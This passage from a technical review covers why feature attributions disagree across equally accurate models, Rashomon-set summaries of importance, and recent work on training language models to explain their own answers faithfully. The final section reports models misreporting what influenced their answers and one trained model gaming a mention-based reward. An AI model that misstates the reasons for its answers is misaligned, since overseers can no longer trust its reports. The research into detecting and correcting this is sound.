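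Shapley estimates can also vary with the rows used to fill in missing features. Under the interventional rule, these background rows come from the rest of the data, and users often take a random sample of 100. For a borrower with both flags set, the Shapley value of x1 in the credit model "x1" is the share of background rows with a clean record. The correct value is 0.50, but a sample of 100 rows will typically give something between 0.45 and 0.55. The value of x2 is always zero, so sampling noise can't change the top feature here, but it can when two features have similar values.

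Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compared this noise with the effect of retraining across four datasets and several kinds of model, including decision trees and neural networks. To measure the effect of retraining, they trained the model with different random seeds and kept the explainer's settings fixed. To measure the noise, they kept the model fixed and drew five different sets of 100 background rows.

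Retraining generally caused more disagreement than drawing new background rows on the two small datasets, which had 392 and 988 rows. On the two large ones, with about 45,000 rows each, drawing new background rows caused more. The small datasets may leave more room for different models to fit equally well, while sampling noise depends on the number of background rows, which was the same for all four datasets.

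In one example from German credit data, a network confidently predicted that an applicant was a bad risk. The first SHAP run identified the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the main reasons. A second run on the same network instead identified savings, checking account status and credit history. For these data, Hwang and colleagues could not attribute all the noise in the explanations to the background rows, because KernelSHAP sampled at most 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets of the 16 features.

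Summarising the background data as a few typical rows made the explanations more consistent across repeated runs. But they could differ sharply from explanations computed from all the training data, so consistent scores are not necessarily accurate.

The gene study also shows how sampling noise can look like disagreement between models. Bensmail calculated SHAP values for the logistic regressions exactly, and two weakly penalised models shared about 48 of their top 50 genes. Under LIME, which uses random samples, two such models shared only 31. Part of this gap may instead arise because SHAP explained the log-odds and LIME explained the probability.

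How much two explanations appear to agree also depends on the measure used. When Bensmail compared the two methods on matched groups of models, the methods shared about 23 of their top 30 genes, but the cosine similarity of their scores was only 0.17. Conversely, Hwang and colleagues found that the distance between explanations could be small even when the top features had changed.

Bensmail rebuilt a published classifier that predicts tumours' resistance to radiation from 22,835 genes, to test whether disagreement between explanations came from the patients or the models. Bensmail trained twenty versions on different samples of patients and explained each on its own test patients. Pairs of versions shared an average of about nine of their top 50 genes. When Bensmail explained one version on two separate groups of 40 patients, the two lists shared about 47 genes. Two versions explained on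 the same 40 patients shared only about ten, so the disagreement came from the models.

These versions were not equally accurate. Their AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random resistant tumour above a random non-resistant one, ranged from 0.75 to 0.88. Some of that variation is due to chance, because each test set had only 183 patients. The result is strong evidence that new training data change the explanation, but weaker evidence that explanations differ between equally accurate models.

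### Whether correlated features are the cause

Few of the studies tested the obvious explanation for these results, which is correlated features. Apicella and colleagues did not measure correlation. Müller and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues varied models, methods and random samples but not the correlation between features, so their comparisons can't show what correlation contributed. Caraker and colleagues did measure correlation in their survey of 77 datasets, but they compared only pairs with a correlation stronger than 0.5.

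Wang and colleagues set the correlation between one pair of features to 0, 0.5 or 1. Of their four settings, only this correlation had a statistically significant effect on how similarly the ten models ranked the features. Higher correlation reduced agreement slightly. This may understate the effect in real tables, because no other features were correlated. Even at the highest setting, a dataset with 30 features had only one feature that was an exact copy of another.

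Bensmail tested the explanation more directly with simulated data. When the data contained two copies of one useful feature, the first copy's share of the credit ranged from about 5% to 98% across 50 models. This variation disappeared when the data instead contained two independent features that were both necessary.

Bensmail also replaced the 1,000 real genes with 50 or 100 principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the genes. The average cosine similarity between explanations rose from 0.93 to 0.99, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. This is consistent with correlation having caused the disagreement. But the replacement also discarded the variation in the data outside those components, and the attributions then scored components instead of genes. Either change could have raised the similarity, so Bensmail does not claim to have established the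 cause.

### What low overlap says about two models

Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap does not prove that two models reach their predictions in different ways. One reason is that a top-k list doesn't show how close the scores are. If the highest scores are nearly equal, two almost identical models can have different top features.

Some attribution methods can also give the same input feature different scores in networks that compute exactly the same function. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through a network's weights, so its scores depend on how the network is built as well as on its outputs.

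Even with a method that uses only outputs, the choice of output matters. A network with two classes usually computes a raw score for each, z₀ and z₁, and converts them into a probability. Adding any function g of the input to both scores leaves the probability unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_1+g}}{e^{z_0+g}+e^{z_1+g}} = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}}$$

Two networks can therefore give every input the same probability while their attributions for z₁ differ. This may have happened in one of Bensmail's experiments, in which 100 neural networks were trained on each of 100 splits of the tumour data. In 79 splits, SHAP revealed a group of two to seven networks whose attributions for z₁ mostly had the opposite sign to those of the other networks. LIME, applied to the same networks' probabilities, revealed no such group.

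Exact interventional Shapley values avoid these problems if they explain the probability itself and use the same background rows for both models. If the scores then differ, the two functions must differ somewhere. But the difference may be slight, or may affect only inputs that never occur, as with the credit models "x1" and "x2".

Models whose explanations overlap heavily can still behave differently. For example, "x1 OR x2" and "x1 AND x2" get identical Shapley values. Whether overlap is high or low, running the models on altered inputs, such as a borrower with only one flag set, gives more direct evidence of how similar they are.

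## Explanations drawn from many models at once

When equally accurate models give different explanations, an analyst can describe the whole set of good models instead of picking one. The description can be a range, a distribution, an average, or a list of points on which the models agree. Each supports different conclusions, as a regression with two identical features shows.

### How much one model relies on a feature

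Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a feature by scrambling it. They give each case the feature's value from another, randomly chosen case, and leave the outcome and the other features alone. Model reliance is the expected loss after scrambling divided by the expected loss before:

$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\mathrm{switch}}(f)}{e_{\mathrm{orig}}(f)}$$

A reliance of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference, and a reliance of 2 means that it doubles the loss.

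Suppose that an outcome y equals z plus independent noise, where z has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.5. The analyst has two exact copies of z, called x1 and x2, and considers the models

$$f_w = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

Because the copies are equal, every one of these models predicts z and has a mean squared error of 0.5. If the analyst scrambles x1, the error becomes w(z − z′) plus the noise, where z′ comes from the other case. Its average square is 2w² + 0.5, so the reliance on x1 is

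$$MR_1(f_w) = \frac{2w^2+0.5}{0.5} = 1+4w^2$$

If the analyst scrambles both columns together, taking both values from the same other case, the error is z − z′ plus the noise for every value of w. The loss rises to 2.5, five times the original.

| w | Loss | Reliance on x1 | Reliance on x2 | Reliance on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
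| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The importance of the pair is fixed, while that of each feature depends on which model the analyst happens to have.

Removing a column and retraining gives different results from scrambling it. Without x1, a new model can use x2 and predict just as well. Without both columns, the best model predicts the average outcome and has a loss of 1.5, which is three times the original loss, compared with five times under scrambling. Scrambling raises the loss more because the old model still bases its predictions on the wrong values. Model reliance therefore measures how a fixed model uses its inputs, which can differ from how much those inputs improve the best possible predictions.

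### The range across all good models

Fisher and colleagues define model class reliance as the lowest and highest reliance on a feature or group of features among the models in the Rashomon set. The analyst supplies the data, a loss function, a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance. An optimisation procedure then finds the two extremes. In the example, reliance ranges from 1 to 5 for each feature and is exactly 5 for the pair.

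If the upper end is low, no good model in the class relies heavily on the feature, and if the lower end is high, every good model does. The ranges for x1 and x2 start at 1, so a good model can do without either one. Only the range for the pair shows that it needs at least one of them, so the analyst has to decide in advance which features to group.

Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which scrambles x1 only among cases with the same x2, to measure reliance on information that is not in x2. If x1 and x2 are exact copies, this measure is 1 in every model because the scrambling changes nothing.

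They applied the ranges to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they fitted flexible regression models to the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and counted a model as good if its loss was no more than about 10% above that of their reference model. Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Scrambling race and sex would therefore increase the squared error of any good model in the class by at most 56%.

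Extending this to COMPAS requires assuming that at least one good model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured proxies for them. The data can't confirm this assumption.

### How reliance on one feature trades off against another

Separate ranges for each feature don't show which combinations of reliance occur. In the example, the two ranges from 1 to 5 would allow a good model that relies on neither feature, but no such model exists. Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, keep the combinations by representing each good model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each feature. The cloud is the set of these points. For the two copies, it is a curve from (5, 1) through (2, 2) to (1, 5), and its downward slope shows that one feature substitutes for the other.

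Dong and Rudin plot how much good models rely on two features at a time. They fitted logistic regressions that predicted which of 7,214 Broward County defendants would reoffend within two years. Among the good models, the maximum reliance was about 1.13 for prior criminal history and about 1.05 for race. Reliance on criminal history was only 1.025 to 1.075 in the models that relied most on race, and reliance on race was below its maximum in the models that relied most on criminal history. They conclude that race tends to be important only when criminal history is not.

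Plots of feature pairs may not show redundancy among larger groups. With three copies of z, the plot for any two copies includes the point (1, 1), because a model can put all its weight on the third. So none of the three plots shows that every good model must use at least one copy.

The cloud can also help an analyst choose a model. Dong and Rudin used survey data on whether drivers would accept a coffee-shop coupon. They treated one feature, whether the driver had anywhere urgent to go, as unreliable because the survey had only asked people to imagine it. They found a model that relied on this feature less than the most accurate model did (1.06 compared with 1.10), but its loss was 3% higher.

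### Allowing for changes in the data

A Rashomon set depends on the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples (same-size samples drawn with replacement) from a simulated dataset of 124 rows. The number of good models ranged from ten to over ten thousand across the samples. They measured a model's reliance on a feature as a difference in loss, with 0 meaning no reliance. For one feature, reliance across good models ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would call the feature dispensable given the first sample but essential given the second.

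Their method finds all the good models in each of B bootstrap samples. For any importance level k, it calculates the share of those models in which feature j has an importance of at most k, and averages the shares:

$$\widehat{RID}_j(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\{f \in \mathcal{R}_b : \phi_j(f,D_b) \le k\}|}{|\mathcal{R}_b|}$$

D_b is the b-th sample, R_b is its Rashomon set and φ_j is the importance measure the analyst chooses. Each sample has equal weight, however many good models it has. With 738 samples, we can be 95% confident that the estimate at any one k is within 0.05 of the value for infinitely many samples.

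The result is a distribution, so an analyst can report a typical importance and a spread as well as the extremes. In four simulations where Donnelly and colleagues knew the true process, intervals from a single dataset contained the true importance in about 95% of tests on new data. The other methods almost always missed it for at least one feature.

The shares depend on how one counts models, so they are not probabilities that a feature matters. In the two-copy example, all values of w fit every sample equally well. For the same models, the median reliance on x1 is 2 if equal ranges of w count equally, but 3 if equal ranges of w² count equally.

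Donnelly and colleagues used the method on 14,614 HIV-infected cells to find genes associated with high activity of the virus. The top gene was LINC00486, which earlier research had not linked to HIV. Averaged over the samples, its importance was above zero in 78% of good decision trees. Good trees therefore commonly use the gene, which is a reason to study it in the laboratory. Donnelly and colleagues also treat this result as strong evidence that the gene is necessary for good models, but its range of importance included zero in 96% of the samples, so almost every sample had a good tree that did not benefit from it. The cells also came from only two donors, and resampling cells does not show how results would vary between people.

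Donnelly and colleagues assume that models with nearly the same loss as the process behind the data also have nearly the same variable importance. This assumption lets them treat the distribution as a fact about that process, but it fails when one feature is an exact copy of another. If the outcome depends only on x2, every model in the example has the same loss as the true process, yet reliance on x1 ranges from 1 to 5 when the true value is 1.

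### Keeping only what the good models agree on

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) explains individual predictions using only statements that hold in every good model. The method leaves out any feature that raised the prediction in some of these models and lowered it in others. It then ranks one remaining feature above another only if its attribution is larger in every good model. The result is a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs of features have no order.

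Their motivating example has an outcome that depends on x1 and x2 in exactly the same way, on x3 more weakly, and on x4 not at all. They trained five neural networks and explained a case in which all the features had the same value. The averaged attributions were 4.65 for x2 and 3.90 for x1, although the two features have the same effect in the true process. Four networks ranked x2 above x1, and the fifth, which was the second most accurate, ranked x1 higher. All five ranked both x1 and x2 above x3, so the partial order contains only those two comparisons. It omits x4 because the sign of its attribution differed between networks.

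A majority vote would allow more statements than unanimous agreement, but those statements can be inconsistent, which can't happen when all the models agree. If three models rank the features A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, which forms a cycle.

Checking every good model is practical for some model classes. In linear regression with squared loss, the coefficients of all the good models form an ellipsoid, and each attribution is a linear function of the coefficients. A formula then gives the largest and smallest possible difference between two attributions. If the difference never changes sign, all the good models rank the two features in the same order.

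This caution is excessive for the two copies of z. In a case where z = 1, their Shapley values relative to the average are w and 1 − w. Each is zero in one of the good models, so the method omits both features, even though their sum is 1 in every model. An analyst could avoid this by checking the sum of the two values.

Laberge and colleagues avoided much of this problem in their house-price example. They removed one of any two features with a rank correlation above 0.55, because they expected correlated features to increase disagreement. With the remaining 15 features and an extra error of up to $200, overall quality was the main reason for one expensive house's predicted price in all the good models. The order of three other features, including garage area, varied between models.

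Laberge and colleagues also compared two COMPAS defendants whom the news organisation ProPublica had contrasted, a 22-year-old Black man with a higher score and a 54-year-old white man with a lower one. Among models whose loss was within 2% of the minimum, age always contributed most to the gap, but race widened it in some models and narrowed it in others. The models were stand-ins for COMPAS that used seven features, while COMPAS uses 137, so they present the analysis as a demonstration of their method and not as a finding about COMPAS.

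### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues call their averaging method DASH. The user trains M models with different random seeds, calculates each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages the results:

$$\bar{\phi}_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_j(f_i)$$

The recommended minimum is 25 models. For each pair of features, the user also divides the average gap between their scores by its standard error, and treats the order as unstable if the result is below 1.96. As the impossibility theorem requires, the method does not give a complete ranking.

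The number of models needed depends on how different two features are. Let Δ be the true average gap between their scores and σ the standard deviation of the gap from one model to the next. Caraker and colleagues give the minimum as

$$M_{\min} = \frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If the gaps are roughly normal, this leaves a 5% chance that the average puts the two features in the wrong order. They also state that 25 models bring the rate of reversals below 1%, but by the same calculation this holds only if Δ is at least about half of σ. If Δ is a tenth of σ, 25 models give the wrong order about 31% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes 271 models. Two features that tie across 25 models may therefore do so only because 25 models are too few to separate them.

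The models must also differ from one another. The paper's short code sample changes only the seed and leaves XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns turned off, so it would train the same model 25 times.

### What an average can hide

An average explanation may not describe any model that anyone uses. Suppose that retraining in the two-copy example always gives w = 0 or w = 1, each half the time. The average Shapley values at z = 1 are 1/2 and 1/2, but the Shapley values for each trained model give all the credit to one feature.

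One reply is to use the average model. Averaging the two models' predictions gives the model with w = 1/2, and because Shapley values are linear in the model, the averaged Shapley values explain this model's predictions exactly. Some scores do not average this way. The two models' average reliance on x1 is 3, but the averaged model's reliance is 2. The absolute values that DASH averages have the same problem. If a feature raises a prediction by 1 in one model and lowers it by 1 in another, its average absolute score is 1, but its score in the averaged model is 0.

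Averages can also hide distinct groups of models, such as the strongly and weakly penalised tumour classifiers that favoured different genes. A range can hide them too, because the range for x1 would be 1 to 5 whether w took every value between 0 and 1 or only the two extremes. A cloud or a full distribution shows the gap. For example, Dong and Rudin's cloud for decision trees had visible clusters, while their cloud for logistic regression on the same data did not. An analyst who finds clusters can report an average for each.

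### Tolerance, model class and sampling

All these summaries depend on which models count as good. The studies above used tolerances from 2% to 10%, without a general rule for choosing one. If the weights on x1 and x2 in the two-copy example can be any non-negative numbers, then at zero tolerance they must sum to 1, and reliance on the pair is exactly 5. If the loss may be 10% higher, the sum can range from about 0.78 to 1.22, and reliance on the pair from 3.8 to 5.4.

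Laberge and colleagues suggest counting the statements that remain at each tolerance and choosing a tolerance where a slight increase would remove few more. This makes the result less sensitive to the exact choice, but the analyst still has to judge how much accuracy matters.

The limits on the model class can matter more than the tolerance. If weights may be negative, the model 3·x1 − 2·x2 also predicts z perfectly, and its reliance on x1 is 37. With no limit on the weights, the range has no upper end. The upper end is 5 if the squares of the weights may sum to at most 1, and 17 if they may sum to at most 5. In Fisher and colleagues' COMPAS study, the upper limit of 3.61 for reliance on age, prior offences and charge was the highest of any model in the class, good or bad. It therefore reflected the constraints on the class, and COMPAS's true reliance could be higher.

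A model class may also be unable to represent the true process. Fisher and colleagues simulated curved relationships and analysed them with linear models. Their intervals were two to four times as wide as ordinary bootstrap intervals. They still covered the true reliance at moderate curvature, when the bootstrap intervals had begun to fail, but they failed too when the curvature was stronger. More data generally made the errors worse, because the intervals narrowed around a wrong answer.

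Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, search several model classes, including decision trees, boosted trees, neural networks and linear models. They count a model as good if its loss is within 5% of the best found in any class. On the breast cancer and car-evaluation data, none of the optimised sparse trees used by an earlier method met this standard, so a set restricted to those trees would contain only models that are good compared with other trees.

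The choice of model class also changed the explanations on data about reoffending. Ewald and colleagues scaled each model's importances so that its top feature scored 1. One feature based on prior offences scored near 0 or near 1 in most sparse trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in many models in the wider set. The wider set contained 178 boosted-tree models, 66 neural networks and 33 ordinary decision trees. These counts partly reflect which settings the search tried, so an average over the set would weight the classes in a way the data do not justify. Ewald and colleagues warn that uneven sampling can distort later analyses. They did not study the effect of the tolerance.

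Sampling is usually unavoidable. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, note that there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible decision trees of depth 4 with ten yes-or-no features. They propose sampling models with different attributions and skipping those whose attributions duplicate another's. In the 2026 version of the paper, Li, Deng and Barnard report that their sampler found at least as wide a range of attributions as an exhaustive search for good trees, with up to about 100 times fewer models.

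Such a sample is suited to reporting a range of explanations, but its average has little meaning because common and rare explanations count equally. Even the range may be too narrow, since an unsampled model's explanation could lie outside it. For the same reason, agreement among all the sampled models does not guarantee agreement across the full set.

### Agreement and causation

Models that agree can all rely on the same non-causal association. In the two-copy example, x1 and x2 might be two thermometers' readings of a temperature z that affects a chemical reaction. Every good model relies on the pair, but changing the readings would not change the reaction.

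Fisher and colleagues prove that reliance can be written in terms of causal effects under strict conditions. The model must give the true average outcome for every combination of features, and no unmeasured variable can cause both the feature and the outcome. The feature must also be able to take each of its values whatever the other features are, which is impossible for a feature that exactly copies another. Adding more models to the set does not make any of these conditions true.

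### Learning about data and explaining a decision

A summary of many models is the right tool for learning what the data allow. A researcher can use it to see which measurements every good model in a class needs, which can replace each other, and which conclusions would hold if a colleague chose a different model. For correlated features, a range of importance values for the group and a cloud of values for its members are more informative than a single ranking.

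An average over good models is unsuitable for explaining a decision that one deployed model made. If a lender uses the model with w = 1, the average would give x2 half the credit, although the lender's model ignores x2.

The other models may still help a rejected applicant challenge the lender's choice. Dong and Rudin found models within their tolerance that predicted reoffending without relying on race. If a lender's model relies on a feature that an equally accurate model does not need, the applicant can ask why the lender did not use the other model.

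## How attributions become training targets for self-explanations

When a language model is asked to explain its answer, it is often wrong about what changed the answer, though the explanation is usually fluent. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven frontier models to end each answer by naming any supplied information it depended on. When a user's suggestion had changed Claude Opus 5.5's answer, the model named the suggestion only 10% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 55% of the time, but it also named the suggestion in 23% of the cases where it had made no difference.

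Several groups now train models to explain themselves more accurately. They get the correct explanations, or the rewards for giving them, from removal effects.

### Why training needs a stand-in for the true reason

Fine-tuning uses prompts paired with the responses a model should give. A person can write a correct translation, but not a correct explanation of a model's answer, because the correct explanation depends on what that model relied on. People could write convincing reasons why a review is negative, but training on them would make the model's explanations more convincing without making them more accurate.

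The correct explanation also differs between models. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) build a separate dataset for each model because a phrase that changes one model's decision may be irrelevant to another's.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the difficulty more generally. Standard training judges each response on its own, but the accuracy of a self-description depends on how the model responds to other inputs. If a model states that it would have answered B without a hint, one can check by running it without the hint. Training can make the description and the behaviour agree by changing either one, but the model learns to describe what it already does only when the description is changed to fit the behaviour.

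### Labelling each text with one word

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used a single word as the label in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They trained two Tulu-2 models, versions of Meta's Llama-2 tuned to follow instructions, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The models judged whether a tweet was positive or negative (Sentiment140), whether one sentence implied another (SNLI), and which of four topics a news headline belonged to (AGNews).

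To make a label, the researchers replaced one word at a time with a redaction mark and measured how far the probability of the model's prediction fell:

$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w}), \qquad w^* = \arg\max_{w \in x} I(w \mid x)$$

Here ŷ is the model's prediction for the text x, and x_{−w} is the text without the word w. The label w* is the word whose removal most lowers the probability of ŷ. In the example "I hate waking up early", w* is "hate".

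They turned each label into three styles of explanation. In the attribution style, the model names the word. In the redaction style, it repeats the text with the word blanked out. In the counterfactual style, it replaces the word to change the prediction, for example "hate" with "love". They then fine-tuned the models on 50,000 explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples from Tulu-2's original training to limit forgetting. The training loss covered only the explanations, not the predictions.

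A model's score is the share of new texts for which the prediction changed after the text was edited as the model's explanation indicated. The table gives this score before and after training.

| Style | Model | Tweets | Sentence pairs | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 7B | 0.120 → 0.300 | 0.199 → 0.457 | 0.248 → 0.199 |
| Attribution | 13B | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
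| Redaction | 7B | 0.102 → 0.271 | 0.244 → 0.355 | 0.237 → 0.323 |
| Redaction | 13B | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
| Counterfactual | 7B | 0.173 → 0.241 | 0.076 → 0.170 | 0.087 → 0.249 |
| Counterfactual | 13B | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

The score rose in 15 of the 18 cases. Training on the correct classifications instead of explanations brought no comparable gain, so the improvement did not come from extra practice at the tasks.

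Doi and colleagues do not explain why the 7B model's attribution score fell on headlines. The model's accuracy at classifying headlines also fell, from 75% to 53%, so labels made from the original model may no longer have described the trained one. But the 13B model's accuracy fell almost as much, from 82% to 60%, and its attribution score rose.

The attribution results are the most reliable. The researchers excluded explanations that broke the format rules, which removed few in the attribution style but most of the untrained models' explanations in the other two styles. For example, they could score the 7B model's redactions for 886 of 5,000 tweets before training and 4,706 after. The before and after scores in those two styles therefore come from largely different texts.

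Even the best scores look low, partly because the labels scored low. On a sample of tweets, removing the label word, which is the most influential word, changed the 7B model's prediction only 34% of the time. With two possible predictions, if removing any one word changes the prediction, removing the most influential word does too. So 34% is the highest score possible from removing one word on those tweets, and the trained model's 30% is close to it.

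Some of the improvement carried over to new settings. When the 7B model could name any number of words in a tweet, training raised its score from 0.216 to 0.451. Training the 13B model to name words in tweets raised its score by 0.072 on sentence pairs and 0.044 on headlines.

### Predicting the answer without a hint

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the explainer, to explain another, the target, which they kept fixed. In one of their three tasks, they added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and ran the target with and without it. The label recorded whether removing the hint changed the target's answer and what the target answered without it. They then fine-tuned the explainer to produce this label from the question and the hint.

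This label is the model's answer to a different input, not a single influential word. An explanation counts as an exact match only if both parts are right. The researchers used each of two models as the target and tested both a copy of it and the other model as explainers.

| Target | Trained copy of the target | Other model, trained | Target itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
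| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although removing the hint changed its answer in about two thirds of the test cases. Training therefore made a large difference regardless of which model gave the explanations.

Each target's own copy also explained it best, so the gap isn't simply due to one model being better at the task. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they altered the target's internal activations and trained explainers to predict the effect. They interpret this as evidence of privileged access, meaning a model can use its own internal workings to explain itself better than another model can.

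A simpler explanation is possible for the hint task. A copy of Qwen3-8B starts with the same knowledge and the same mistakes as the original, so it can often predict the original's answer by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself, without knowing how the original used the hint.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense, because fine-tuning changes the explainer but not the target. A fixed target keeps the labels correct throughout training and prevents the explainer from improving its score by changing the behaviour it has to explain.

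### Rewarding a mention only when it is due

Cheah and colleagues trained models to write explanations in their own words, using reinforcement learning, which makes responses with higher rewards more likely. They first ran a model on a question, then inserted a word or phrase and ran it again. If Y and Y′ are the two answers and Z′ is the explanation of the second one, the influence I, the mention M and the reward r are

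$$I = \mathbf{1}\{Y' \neq Y\}, \qquad M = \mathbf{1}\{\text{the insertion appears in } Z'\}, \qquad r = \mathbf{1}\{M = I\}$$

where **1** is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The model earns the reward if it mentions an insertion that changed its answer or leaves out one that did not.

The insertions were either random words that fitted the grammar, such as "smilingly", or opinions in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C." For each prompt, the model wrote 16 explanations, and training favoured those whose reward was above the group's average. The updates applied only to the explanation, with the answer already in place.

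The insertion was influential in half the training cases and had no effect in the other half. The balance matters because a model that never mentions the insertion earns the full reward whenever the insertion had no effect. Zhou and colleagues tried a variant of this reward without balancing the cases, and the suggestion was non-influential in about 79% of their samples. Their model hardly ever credited the suggestion, and its ability to tell influential suggestions from non-influential ones stayed at chance. They also changed two other parts of the set-up, so they draw no conclusion about the original method.

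Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation, across a dataset, between an insertion's influence on the prediction and its mention in the explanation. This correlation is zero for a model that always or never mentions the insertion. They trained on questions about everyday social situations and questions about whether one statement follows from another, then tested on held-out questions of the same kinds and on two other datasets.

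| Model and insertion | Before training | After training | After training, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |

If half the insertions are influential and the model makes both kinds of error equally often, a correlation of 0.664 means that the model correctly mentions or omits the insertion about 83% of the time. The gains for random words almost disappeared on the other datasets.

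It is less clear whether training on one kind of insertion helps with the other, because the paper's text and results table disagree. In the text, training Llama on random words raised its correlation on opinions to 0.178. The table lists 0.057 for that case and 0.178 for the reverse, training on opinions and testing on random words.

Whether an explanation mentions a word is also a loose measure of the explanation's quality. In one example, inserting "tutorially" into an answer option about giving directions in an organised fashion made Llama switch to another option. After training, Llama's explanation argued that the person had no need to give directions in "a tutorially fashion". It earned the reward for mentioning the word, although it did not state that the word had changed the answer.

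The labels may also become outdated during training. Cheah and colleagues measured which insertions were influential only once, using the model before training. As training changes the model, an insertion may start or stop affecting the model's answer. They warn that part of the measured gain may come from the model's decisions moving towards the old labels instead of from better explanations.

Reinforcement learning may have been important for getting the models to report an influence. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. When the insertion was an opinion, the correlation between Qwen3-8B's answers and the truth rose from about zero to about 0.6. But when asked to explain their decisions, these fine-tuned models rarely mentioned the influence.

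### Rewriting only the final line

Zhou and colleagues' own method, CREDIT, applies ordinary fine-tuning directly to the statement the user reads. The model learns to end each response with a line that names the supplied information its answer relied on, or says "none".

The researchers first ask a question together with a piece of information s that supports a known answer, such as a user's suggestion. The model writes its reasoning, an answer a and a final attribution line. They then remove s and sample four new answers. Let a_s be the answer that s supports and c the number of the four new answers that match it. The label is

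$$\mathrm{influence}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a_s \text{ and } c \le 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } a \ne a_s \text{ or } c \ge 3 \\ \text{none} & \text{if } a = a_s \text{ and } c = 2 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a user suggests Paris and the model answers Paris. The researchers also sample four answers without the suggestion, so that the label depends less on one random response. If three or four of these answers are Paris, the label is 0 because the model probably didn't need the suggestion. If at most one is Paris, the label is 1. The researchers discard cases with exactly two matches.

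They then replace only the final line, leaving the model's reasoning and answer unchanged. If the suggestion influenced the answer, they credit the user and add, "I would not have given this answer without it." If it didn't, they write that the answer relied on nothing supplied. They fine-tune the model on the resulting responses, which cover user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI.

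The measure of success is balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often the model credits influential information, and how often it leaves out non-influential information. A model that always credits the information, never credits it, or guesses at random scores 0.50.

On user suggestions, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86. Before training, its explanations credited none of the influential suggestions. Afterwards, they missed 14% of them and wrongly credited 14% of the non-influential ones. Two more training runs with different random seeds scored 0.87 and 0.90. The score of the larger Qwen3-14B rose from 0.80 to 0.90, and the scores of two models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from about 0.6 to 0.87 and 0.85.

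Comparisons with other training methods show that the gain came from the labels and where the researchers applied them. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy stayed at 0.50 when they shuffled the labels among the examples. When they instead put the acknowledgment in the model's reasoning, it was 0.74 in the reasoning but still 0.50 in the final line.

Scores over all suggestions can make the task look easier than it is. A rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influences them. Answers that match the suggestion are a better test, and the rule scores 0.50 on them. On these answers, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77. In most of the remaining false credits, the trained model credited a matching suggestion for an answer it would have given anyway.

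The training carried over to some kinds of information it had not included. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for answers in a question's metadata, but stayed at about 0.6 for notes in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation). Training on user suggestions alone lowered the score for search results from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model learned to attribute its answers only to users.

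Zhou and colleagues recalculated the influence labels for each trained model before scoring it, so the test measures whether the final line describes that model's own behaviour. But the training can make the final line less consistent with the reasoning. When the trained Qwen3-8B drafted an attribution in its reasoning, the final line contradicted that draft 26% of the time, compared with 2% before training.

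### Explanations that let another model predict the answer

The previous methods specify what an explanation should mention or predict. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead test whether a model's written reasoning helps a second model, called the simulator, to predict its answer to an altered question. The reasoning passes if

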